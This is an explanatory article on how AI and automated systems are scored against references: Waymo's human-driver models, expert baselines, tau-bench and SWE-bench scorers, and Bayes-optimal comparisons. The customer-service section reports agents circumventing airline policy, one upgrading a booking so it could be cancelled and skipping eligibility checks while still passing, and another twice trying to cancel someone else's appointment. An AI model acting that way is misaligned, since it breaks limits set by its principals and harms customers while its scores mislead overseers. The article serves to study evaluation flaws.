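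The model's crashes are part of what makes it realistic. When the oncoming car crossed the lane at a middling angle, most people in the simulator collided with it, probably because they couldn't tell which side would be safe. The model collided in 82% of its runs, but in only 52% when the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans. In another experiment, they removed the gradual build-up of surprise, so the model re-evaluated its plan at every step. It then avoided every crash with the car that came straight through at the intersection. But when the oncoming car came only partly into its lane, the model usually crashed because it braked to a stop too early to steer clear, whereas most people escaped by steering towards the shoulder. Both changes made the model less like the human drivers it was meant to represent, even where they made it drive better.

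An evaluator therefore has to decide what the reference is for. Waymo describes the Reference Driver as careful and competent, but Schumann and colleagues judged it by how closely it reproduced human behaviour, including the collisions. An automated car could crash four times out of five in the middling-angle scenario and still match it. That crash rate may fairly describe what we can expect from a person, but it's a low standard for a machine that can plan faster.

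### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from between stopped vehicles, and reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also states that Waymo's "peer-reviewed model" predicts a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

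Waymo did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON better than the Reference Driver. It was probably not the Reference Driver, since the journal did not accept that paper until May. Schumann and colleagues also say their model still needs work to handle pedestrians stepping into the road and road users hidden behind other objects.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the assumed response time. If the car and the human both brake at 7.6 m/s², the UN model's figure, and braking takes no time to build up, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 m of road and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.3 m. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.1 m difference in just under 0.3 seconds, so the advantage amounts to starting to brake that much sooner. A computer may well react that much faster than a person. But the UN's two models typically differed from real drivers by 0.5 and 0.7 seconds,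 and an error of the same size in Waymo's model could erase the advantage or more than double it.

The comparison also seems to take the car's speed as given. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, places the collision in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation and noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the regulator wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings.

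A careful driver might have passed the school at 10 mph. We can't use a model that takes over at 17 mph, when the child appears, to judge whether 17 mph was the right speed. Waymo says the Reference Driver can represent this kind of anticipation, so a later version might address the regulator's question. But the three scenarios that Schumann and colleagues tested all concern the response to a conflict that another car has caused.

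### When the company under test writes the standard

Waymo built NIEON, ran the crash simulations and reported that its own system had done better than NIEON. Kusano and all five co-authors worked for Waymo, as did four of the seven researchers behind the Reference Driver. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a company in this position makes many choices that affect the outcome, such as λ, the scenarios and how to rebuild each scene, and it benefits if those choices favour its product.

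The usual reply is that other people can check published work. Waymo has released the Reference Driver's research code under a non-commercial licence that allows benchmarking in scientific papers, so anyone with the right skills can change λ or try the model on new emergencies. This kind of checking can succeed. Olleja and colleagues, at universities in Sweden and Britain, examined open-source versions of the two UN models and found faults in both.

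Outsiders can't repeat Waymo's comparisons, though, because the code lets them run the reference but not Waymo's driving system. The Santa Monica statement is even harder to check, because Waymo published the 14 mph figure without the response time it was based on or any range of uncertainty. A regulator could solve much of this by choosing the scenarios and the reference, then having the company run its system under supervision.

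Crash records provide a check that needs no driver model. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile that were serious enough to report to the police, and they ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which of Waymo's incidents a reasonable person would have reported. This introduces some uncertainty, but probably not enough to explain a gap of this size.

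This is stronger evidence about overall safety than 16 simulations. However, it compares Waymo's cars with a human average that includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The cars could be much safer than that average and still do worse than an attentive driver in a particular kind of emergency. A crash rate also can't show whether anyone could have avoided a given collision, so evaluators will still need models like NIEON.

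### Beating the best of 24 experts

For many skills, nobody has a model of an expert, so evaluators recruit human experts. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research, using eight open-ended tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions, so the test measured judgement more than programming. The standard for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts.

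The experts' results are a baseline here, not an answer key, so Opus 5.5 could score well with experiments that none of them had considered. Using a baseline also means nobody has to explain or reproduce how an expert thinks, which is a difficulty with the driving models. But the meaning of the 2.3 still depends on who the experts were and how they worked.

The standard is the best expert's performance on a task, so the number of experts matters. Suppose that one qualified researcher in ten would do outstandingly well on a particular task. If three people attempt it, the chance that at least one does outstandingly well is 27%. If 24 people attempt it, the chance is 92%. Even if the experts' average ability stays the same, the standard therefore rises with the number who attempt each task, not with the total number recruited.

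Luck can also raise the human standard, because the best attempt may come from someone who happened to try the right experiment first and would do worse on a second, similar task. NIEON benefits similarly when Waymo keeps the best of its three manoeuvres. Luck can also favour the AI if evaluators run a model many times and report its best run, so a fair comparison should treat human and model attempts the same way.

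The choice of experts can make a model look better or worse. Someone who has worked on almost the same problem for years may know which experiments will fail, while an equally able researcher from a neighbouring field has to find out. A model would therefore look better compared with generalists than with specialists, even if both groups had excellent credentials.

Experts' performance also depends on their working conditions, pay and motivation. With only a few hours, unfamiliar tools and no colleagues to consult, they will probably do worse than they would in their own laboratories, especially on open-ended problems where good ideas take time. The measure also favours some ways of working. If a score counts only the computing power used, a researcher who thinks for a week and then runs one decisive experiment looks very efficient, while one who saves time by running ten experiments at once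 looks wasteful. The second researcher might be the better hire in an ordinary laboratory, where salaries and deadlines matter too.

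## How do reference solutions decide whether an agent completed a task?

Customer-service work is easier to score than driving or research because much of it leaves a record. If an agent cancels a flight, the cancellation appears in the airline's database.

Tau-bench, from the company Sierra, is the benchmark mentioned earlier that runs a stored solution and compares the resulting database with the agent's. Tau-bench and its successor, tau2-bench, simulate businesses such as an airline and an online shop, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy that the agent must follow.

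### One cancellation, step by step

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes an airline task from tau2-bench in which a customer wants to cancel a reservation and the policy does not allow it. The task runs roughly as follows:

1. The benchmark loads a fresh copy of the airline's database. A language model plays the customer, with instructions that include the booking details and what the customer wants.
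2. The customer opens with a short request to cancel. The agent asks for the missing details and looks up the reservation, using tools that only read the database.
3. The agent either refuses or calls a tool named cancel_reservation, which changes the database.
4. After the conversation, the scorer runs the stored reference actions on a clean copy of the database. The right response here is to refuse, so the reference changes nothing.
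5. The scorer compares the two final databases. According to *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same airline tasks, they must match exactly.

In Im's example, the agent cancelled the reservation, so the two databases differed and the agent failed. The software did not stop the cancellation. As *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out, the policy document warns twice that the booking system does not check its own cancellation rules, so the agent has to apply them.

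If the policy had allowed the cancellation, the agent could have looked up the customer and the reservation in either order and still passed. The main advantage of comparing final states is that agents can pass by taking different steps to the same result.

The original tau-bench also checks the agent's replies for required text, but this check is too lenient with numbers. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* shows that it accepts the required digits inside a longer number, so a reply of 3270 passes if the right answer is 327.

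### Right result, forbidden route

A final-state comparison can fail an agent that completed the task correctly if the task has more than one acceptable outcome. For example, if a customer asks for any morning flight and two flights have seats at the same price, the reference solution books one of them, and an agent that books the other fails. Benchmark designers can avoid this by writing tasks with only one acceptable outcome, although real customers often leave the choice open.

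An agent that reaches the right result in the wrong way is harder to evaluate. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer phone calls, notes that the final state of the database can't show whether the agent disclosed protected information or took a prohibited action along the way.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a tau2-bench task in which an agent got full credit despite apparently violating the airline's policy. A customer asked to cancel two reservations. The agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown any of the flights. Under the formal rules that Soteria's developers wrote from the policy, both the upgrade and the missing check were violations. The agent committed 29 violations of these rules across the 50 airline tasks.

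The upgrade is a doubtful example, though. If the benchmark also compares cabin classes, the databases could match only if the reference solution had upgraded the reservation too. In that case, the benchmark's designers and Soteria's developers probably read the policy differently. The missing check is a clearer example because looking something up doesn't change the database, so a scorer that checks only the final state can't detect whether the agent did it.

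This kind of failure is common. Im cites a 2026 study by Ella Rabinovich and colleagues of tau2-bench's airline tasks, which found that 8 to 17% of state-changing calls broke policy even though the final state matched the reference. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that in a standard agent's passing runs, 25.4% of successful changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the shop tasks lacked a lookup the policy required beforehand. These figures depend on the agent and on how the researchers turned the policy into rules, so the higher rates in *PolicyGuide* don't mean that agents have become more careless.

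In a passing run, the agent made the same change as the reference solution, so skipping a lookup did no damage to the database. But an agent that cancels without checking eligibility will do the same for the next customer, who may not be eligible.

### Matching the actions one by one

Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform for testing agents on tasks such as sending emails, compares the agent's actions with a reference trajectory, meaning a recorded sequence of correct actions. Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation* sets out the procedure:

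1. The scorer counts the calls to each tool. The agent's counts must equal the reference's, although an evaluator can allow extra messages to the user.
2. The scorer looks for an agent action to match each reference action. Some details, such as an email's recipient, must be identical. For others, such as the body of the email, a language model decides whether the two versions are equivalent.
3. The scorer checks the order. If an action depends on earlier ones, the agent must have done those first. Actions that don't depend on each other can come in any order.
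4. Where timing matters, the agent must act within a set window, for example from 5 seconds before the reference time to 20 seconds after it.

This procedure can detect a skipped lookup if the reference includes one, and it would reject an unrecorded upgrade as an extra call. But it also rejects some good work. One email to two people may serve the user just as well as two separate emails, but the call counts differ, so an agent fails if it chooses the version that the reference doesn't use.

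Matching can also pass an agent that did the task badly. An agent could look up a flight's status, ignore the answer and still make the same calls as the reference. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats matching scores as a measure of how closely an agent follows a reference, not of whether it completed the task. The paper's software checks the final state separately and gives that check priority.

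Arora and colleagues' software lets a reference list several valid routes and compares the agent with the one that fits best, which reduces wrongful rejections. They warn that this makes the score optimistic, because the software selects the route after the agent has acted. Someone also has to think of every valid route in advance.

The two methods make different mistakes, as the table shows.

| What the agent does | Final-state comparison | Action matching |
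|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right state by a valid route that nobody recorded | Pass | Fail |
| Reaches the right state but skips a required lookup | Pass | Fail if the reference includes the lookup |
| Reaches a different state that is equally acceptable | Fail | Usually fail |
| Attempts a forbidden change that the system blocks, then reaches the right state | Pass | Fail |

Evaluators can check both the agent's calls and the final state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, checks the required calls, their order, the expected final state and the data that must not change, and reports each result separately. In one task, GPT-5.5 tried twice to cancel an appointment that belonged to someone else. The system refused both times, so the protected data stayed intact, but the call log recorded the attempts. A single pass or fail result would not distinguish an agent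 that followed the rule from one that the system stopped.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

Programming benchmarks must also allow for alternative solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-checked problems from open-source Python projects. An agent edits the project's code, and the scorer then runs tests on it. Like a final-state comparison, the tests should accept any repair that works.

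Many benchmarks use tests, not the reference solution itself, to decide whether an agent completed a task, and these tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reported an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might call a new function by the name the original programmer chose, even though the problem description never mentions that name.

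The audit covered 138 problems, so at least 82 had faulty tests, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent that repaired every program correctly, but not always in the way the tests required, could score as low as 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. A gain beyond that could mean that a model had become better at programming, or only better at guessing what the tests required.

We can't apply the 59.4% to the other problems, because OpenAI looked for faults in problems that models often failed, and a test that rejects correct solutions causes frequent failures. The share of faulty problems across the whole benchmark is probably much lower, but it is at least 16%.

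OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on some of its problems and solutions. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that rejects every other correct one, so it may outscore a model that programs better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### An agent that drafts the reference solutions

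Writing reference solutions by hand is slow, and agents can now do much of the work. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents that operate an Android phone by typing commands instead of tapping the screen. To find out which tasks could be solved with commands, the study used a separate agent, Claude Code, to draft a solution to each one.

This agent had information that the evaluated agents lacked. It could read transcripts of earlier attempts at the same task by various models, the instructions those models had received, and documentation on the simulated phone. It then worked in a loop:

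1. It read the earlier attempts and noted what had worked and what had gone wrong.
2. It wrote the shortest sequence of commands that it expected to succeed.
3. It ran the sequence on a freshly reset phone, and the benchmark's own checking program returned a pass or a fail.
4. A human reviewer accepted the solution or gave general advice, for example that the agent had forgotten to restart an app. The reviewer never revealed the expected answer.

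The agent had up to five attempts at each task. Three outside professionals then reran every accepted solution and inspected its steps, and a solution counted only if all three approved it.

The agent had to pass the benchmark's check without reading the checking program's code or writing a known answer straight into its commands. The reviewers also rejected lucky shortcuts. In one task, the agent must set a photo of a tiger as a profile header, and the right file is named tiger.jpg. An agent that can't see images could pass by reading the file name, so the researchers classed the task as one that commands can't properly solve.

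The process produced solutions to 103 of the 116 tasks (88.8%) in the AndroidWorld benchmark and 101 of the 117 in MobileWorld. The best command-line agent in the study succeeded on 71.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks. Gu and colleagues call 88.8% a ceiling, although five failed attempts at a task don't prove that it has no solution. Still, most of the tasks they excluded have an obvious obstacle, such as having to take a photo or read a receipt from an image.

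The reference solutions averaged 3.7 steps on AndroidWorld, against 15.2 for that best agent. The comparison is not a fair measure of skill, because the averages cover slightly different sets of tasks and the drafting agent had already read other agents' mistakes. That extra information also makes the approach practical, since an agent that knows more about the task doesn't have to be more capable than the agents under test.

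Human review is still essential. The drafting agent and the best evaluated agent were both Claude Code, so they may share some weaknesses. If the benchmark's checking program accepts a wrong result, rerunning the solution will not reveal the error.

### The scorer that left its own work behind

Even a correct reference solution can produce wrong scores. Junjie Chen's audit, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a case in software built around the original tau-bench. At the end of a conversation, tau-bench's scorer works in the same database that the agent has been using:

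1. It records a hash, a short fingerprint, of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database and runs the reference solution there.
3. It records a hash of the result and compares the two.

The scorer never restores the agent's version of the database after resetting it. This doesn't affect the first score, which tau-bench's standard program uses, because the scorer takes the agent's fingerprint before the reset. But Chen's evaluation software scored each conversation again after the session ended. By then the database contained the reference solution's changes, and the scorer credited them to the agent.

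Chen demonstrated the fault with an agent that changes nothing and only says goodbye. In the second reading, that agent passed the database check on a task that required changes.

The fault affected an experiment of 4,320 episodes, or complete conversations. Chen had run four agents on 30 of the shop tasks, with six language models playing the customer in two languages, and repeated each combination three times. The models' provider offered no way to reproduce the conversations, so Chen reran each agent's tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals character for character, which is strong evidence that the replay was accurate.

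The number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the right text in the replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Success in the faulty reading | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% |

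The correction turned 1,244 passes into failures and no failures into passes, as expected, because the fault could only help an agent that had got the database wrong. The error differed between agents because those that got the database wrong more often had more failures that could be wrongly counted as passes.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus took the lead. DeepSeek's original lead was 0.3 points, too small to be meaningful. Qwen3.7-Plus's corrected lead over DeepSeek is 8.8 points, with a 95% range of about 2 to 16, so that reversal is probably real for tasks like these. Qwen3.7-Plus's 1.2-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max could easily be chance.

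The corrected 65.5% is also a provisional measure of success, because it still relies on the lenient check of numbers in the replies and covers only 30 tasks and one provider.

Users of tau-bench had already reported the underlying fault. One found that the scorer also adds the reference actions to the record of the agent's actions. In a public archive of agent runs, 1,523 of 2,334 airline records ended with reference actions, and 58 contained the complete reference solution even though the agent had never called a tool. Anyone judging the agents from those records could have credited them with work they had not done.

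tau2-bench avoids the problem by running the agent's calls and the reference actions in separate, newly created databases. Replaying calls has its own difficulties, though. Some tools return different results at different times, and a tool may change the database and then report an error, which can leave the replay in a different state from the original.

Simple tests would have exposed the fault before the experiment. An agent that does nothing should fail any task that requires a change, the reference solution should pass, and scoring should not change the database. Chen built eight such checks and tried them on scorers with planted faults. The checks detected 54 of the 57 faults that measurably changed a scorer's behaviour, without calling a language model. But Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the checks may do worse on faults that nobody has anticipated. None of the checks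 detected the lenient matching of numbers.

### Scorers compared with people

To find out how often a sound scorer is right, an evaluator needs a judgement that doesn't come from the reference solution. In a November 2026 study, Im ran two agents, on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, through 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench's airline and shop tasks. Two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing the reference solutions or any automated verdict. For each episode, they decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

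Im compared four automated methods with these labels:

- **Native scoring** is the benchmark's own comparison with the reference.
- **The model judge**, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the tool calls, and returned a pass or a fail.
- **The judge with the policy** had the airline's or shop's full policy as well.
- **The boundary check** used only two facts, whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

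The table shows how well each method agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes.

| Method | Agreed with the annotators | Passed, but annotators said fail | Failed, but annotators said pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Boundary check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
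| Model judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

Native scoring did best, but its verdict still differed from the annotators' in nearly one episode in five. It was more likely to fail good work than to pass bad work. The model judge passed almost everything, including 92.3% of the episodes that native scoring failed. When it judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so its consistency did not show that it was accurate.

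The annotators identified 11 episodes in which the agent made a change it should not have made, like the forbidden cancellation. The model judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Native scoring and the boundary check failed all 11, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because of how Im defined the group. An episode counted only if the agent had changed the database when the reference called for no change. The boundary check tests for exactly that, and native scoring would also be expected to fail such an episode because the databases would differ.

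The judge's failure is more informative because nothing in the definition made it likely. Im tried a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 120 labelled episodes, and found that giving it the policy made it stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. It passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy and none with it, but with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had found entirely correct.

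The boundary check takes few resources to run, but it doesn't test whether the content of a change is correct. An agent that books the wrong flight passes as long as the task called for a booking. The check also relies on the benchmark's reference to specify whether a task should produce a change, so a company using it on real conversations would have to specify this for each type of request.

The human labels have limits too. The two annotators were Im and a colleague, who may share assumptions. They agreed least on whether the agent had followed policy, giving the same answer in 65% of episodes at first and 74% after meeting to settle the criteria. Flaws in the final policy labels, as much as in the four methods, may explain why no method matched the labels better than a rule that calls every episode compliant, which would be right 68.8% of the time.

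Im suggests turning each clause of a policy into a rule that a program can check against individual actions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* did this for the airline tasks and had the program block any call that broke a rule. In 100 episodes, the program blocked 33 calls, including 14 ineligible cancellations, and the agent's success rate rose by 15 percentage points. The paper also tested the rules on the benchmark's reference solutions. The program blocked none of their 49 database changes, so the rules were not too strict, at least on these tasks.

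## Does an agent compute the same thing as an optimal reference?

The methods so far score what an agent did, such as its chess moves, its braking or its changes to a database. For some small tasks, an evaluator can also compare how the agent and an optimal agent arrive at their outputs, because the optimal agent is known from theory and its internal states are easy to write down. The coin predictor described earlier is one such optimal agent.

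### An agent that only has to count

An agent is Bayes-optimal if it starts with the true odds of every task it might face, revises those odds by Bayes' rule after each observation, and always chooses whatever does best on average under the revised odds. For the coin drawn from a bag, the whole calculation reduces to counting. The agent can hold its counts as two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. Heads adds 1 to α, tails adds 1 to β, and the earlier formula for the chance of heads becomes

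α / (α + β).

After heads, tails, heads, α is 3 and β is 2, which again gives 3/5. The agent can forget the order of the tosses, because the order contains no further information about the coin. Statisticians use the term "sufficient statistic" for a summary that keeps all the relevant information.

A Bayes-optimal agent is optimal only on average, so it can still be wrong about a particular coin. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the agent will predict 50% before the first toss.

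The same idea applies to actions. In a two-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown chances of paying out. Suppose one lever has paid out once in two pulls and the other is untried. The agent estimates a 50% chance for both, but it pulls the untried lever because it will learn more that way and can use what it learns on later pulls. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track. The optimal driver first brakes a few times to find out how slippery the surface is, even though this slows the first run.

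To play a simple bandit optimally, an agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each lever. The Gittins index turns a lever's counts into a single value that includes the benefit of learning more about that lever. The agent pulls the lever with the highest index.

### When one machine simulates another

A recurrent neural network reads one input at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers, after each one. Both the network and the coin-counting agent are therefore state machines. When a machine in state s receives input x, it produces an output f(x, s) and moves to state g(x, s). The counting agent's state is the pair (α, β), and the network's state is its memory.

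Machine M simulates machine N if a single rule, φ, translates every state of N into a state of M and meets two conditions for every input x and every state s that N can reach:

- **Transitions:** φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)). Letting N take a step and then translating its new state gives the same result as translating first and letting M take the step.
- **Outputs:** f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s)). M gives the same output from the translated state as N gives from the original.

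If M simulates N and N also simulates M, the two are computationally equivalent.

Two of the coin predictors described earlier are equivalent in this sense. One counts heads and tails, and the other counts heads and tosses. The rule φ(h, t) = (h, h + t) translates the first predictor's state into the second's. If the next toss is tails, the first predictor moves to (h, t + 1), which translates to (h, h + t + 1), the state the second predictor reaches. Subtracting heads from tosses translates in the opposite direction.

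### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to compare trained networks with optimal agents on 14 tasks that can be solved mathematically. Ten were prediction tasks: three with coins, three with three-sided dice, two with waiting times and two with numbers drawn from a bell curve. The other four were two-armed bandits.

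Every episode lasted 20 steps and had a new coin, die or pair of levers. After training, the network's weights stayed fixed, so anything it learned about a new coin had to be in its memory. The researchers trained ten networks on each task, each from a different random starting point.

For the prediction tasks, they measured the difference in behaviour by KL divergence, which is the average extra loss that results when a predictor's probabilities differ from the reference's. If the optimal prediction is 60% heads, the divergence is about 0.0008 when the network predicts 58% and about 0.02 when it predicts 50%. They added up the divergences over the 20 steps and averaged the totals over 500 episodes.

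For bandits, the researchers used a different measure, total reward, because several policies can be optimal. When two levers have identical odds, for example, either is a good first choice. Comparing actions would penalise such harmless differences, much as counting only Stockfish's first choice does in chess. The bandit reference is probably very close to optimal but not exactly so, because the proof that the Gittins index is optimal assumes that play continues indefinitely.

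The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. In most of the tasks, the researchers also ran them for 30 steps, ten more than in training, and the match generally held. This is evidence that the networks had not just stored a table of 20-step sequences.

The comparison of internal states took four steps:

1. The researchers gave both agents the same inputs. In the bandits, these were the actions and rewards from the trained network's own play.
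2. They reduced the network's memory, which had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, to as many numbers as the optimal agent's state. This kept at least 88% of the variation in the trained networks' memories.
3. They trained a small network to serve as φ on 500 episodes, and tested it on 500 others.
4. They calculated a state error and an output error. The state error is the average squared difference between the translated state and the state the other agent had actually reached. The output error compares an agent's outputs with the outputs the other agent gives from the translated state, using KL divergence or reward.

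When φ translated the networks' states into the optimal agents' states, both errors were very low, so the optimal agents simulated the networks well. In the opposite direction, the state error was usually low but the output error often wasn't, so the networks did not always simulate the optimal agents.

### Two states where one would do

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep information they don't need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both leave the optimal agent in the state (3, 2), but they may leave the network with two different memories. Both memories can then be translated to (3, 2), but φ can't translate back correctly because it maps (3, 2) to only one memory, which will be wrong for at least one of the sequences.

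The network's loss depends only on its predictions, so nothing in training pushes it to merge the two memories. It could therefore use far more states than it needs. Over 20 tosses, the optimal agent can be in only 231 different states, while a machine that kept every history separate would need more than two million.

Once the network and the optimal agent behave the same way, the optimal agent is almost guaranteed to simulate the network. Suppose their predictions agreed after every possible sequence. If two sequences left the network in the same state, its predictions would be identical from then on, and so would the optimal agent's. Different pairs of counts always lead to different predictions eventually, so the two sequences must have the same counts. Every network state would therefore correspond to exactly one pair of counts. The experiment also shows that this correspondence is simple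 enough for a small network to learn, but the real test of whether the two agents compute in the same way is whether the network simulates the optimal agent.

The method may partly explain the failure in that direction. To put a translated state into the network, the researchers set the two to four main components of its memory and fixed all the others at their averages. If the network uses those other components, fixing them will make its outputs worse even if it has merged the two histories.

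Redundant memories don't make the network's predictions worse. If both memories predict 3/5 and continue to give the same prediction as each other after every later toss, the network has the information it needs and uses it correctly.

### Why an untrained network can look optimal

Even networks with random weights often had a low state error. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large untrained network sends almost every input history to a different point in its memory. A flexible enough φ can then learn to recover the counts from that memory. A low state error therefore shows that the counts are recoverable, but not that the network uses them. Probes, which are small models trained to read a given fact from another model's internal states, have the same limitation.

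An untrained network's predictions are arbitrary, while the optimal agent makes good predictions from the translated state, so their outputs disagree and the output error is high. The evaluator also needs the untrained network as a control, to find out how low the state error can be before any learning.

### Adding a reason to compress

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to six kinds of task and tried to make networks that matched the optimal agent more closely. They used predictive coding, the idea from neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next.

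The two networks compared had almost the same design. Both had a memory followed by a narrow summary layer, which fed the part that chose actions. One network learned only from reward. In the other, the memory and summary layer learned to predict the next observation and reward, and training also penalised large changes in the summary from one step to the next.

In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, opening the other wins 10, and listening loses 1 point and gives a clue that is right 70% or 80% of the time. The optimal agent's state is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. If the tiger stays where it is, hearing it on the left, right and left again gives the same probability as hearing it once on the left. In another version the tiger sometimes moves, so recent sounds count for more and the order matters.

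The table gives the state error in the difficult direction, from the optimal agent's states to the network's summary layer.

| Task | Network trained on reward | Network trained to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Moving tiger, clues 70% accurate | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| Bandit with an informative lever | 0.513 | 0.023 |
| Cart seeking a hidden goal | 0.305 | 0.132 |

In the ordinary bandit, both networks earned close to the optimal reward, so comparing their scores would not have shown that their summaries differed. In the third task, one of ten levers gives 5 points and the other nine give 1, while an eleventh gives a small reward that identifies the best lever. The optimal agent pulls the eleventh lever first and the best lever after that. The network trained on reward learned to pull the eleventh lever but didn't use the information consistently. Only the predicting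 network learned the optimal policy.

However, the predicting networks did not become equivalent to the optimal agents. Prediction produced a compact summary layer for choosing actions, but the networks carry information from one step to the next in their memory, which remained redundant and matched the optimal agents poorly. In the ordinary bandit, the memory's state error was 0.21 for the predicting network and 0.11 for the network trained on reward.

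The compact summary may help a network generalise when conditions change. Both networks were trained on the moving tiger with 70% accurate clues, then tested with 80% accurate clues. The predicting network scored −15.9, near the optimum, and the other scored −25.6. But the two networks also differed in how they had learned, so compactness may not be the cause.

### A street map as the reference

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can look back at the whole sequence at each step instead of updating a fixed-size memory. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore developed tests that use only a model's outputs. The reference is a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

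The study trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A ride's state is its current intersection and destination.

The usual check is whether the model's most likely next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. When the board has 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and chooses a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because a column is illegal only when it is full.

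They proposed two tests that look further ahead:

- **Compression:** Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination must allow the same continuations. The test samples 30 continuations after one route and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.
- **Distinction:** Two routes that end in different states must differ in at least some of the continuations they allow. The test measures how many of these differences the model reproduces, and how many of the differences it makes are real.

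These tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two different states of a machine with no redundant states, some sequence is valid from one and invalid from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test that checks only the next turn can miss the difference.

Three sets of routes gave very different results. In the table, distinction is the share of true differences that the model reproduced. The last column gives the share of valid routes when a random legal turn replaced the model's choice 10% of the time.

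| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random routes | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The 100% figures for the next turn are rounded, since no model was perfect. The model trained on random routes also scored 100% on the compression test when the test looked only one turn ahead, but it scored 50% on full continuations. Many intersections allow the same turns, so a model can confuse two of them and still choose a legal turn. The mistake appears only later, when the streets that follow differ.

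The compression test is strict because a single disagreement counts as a failure. If each of the 30 continuations had 40 turns, a model that randomly disagreed with itself on about one turn in 1,700 would fail half the time. However, Vafa and colleagues report that the number of continuations made little difference to the results. Random errors would cause more failures with more continuations, so the disagreements are probably concentrated in certain places.

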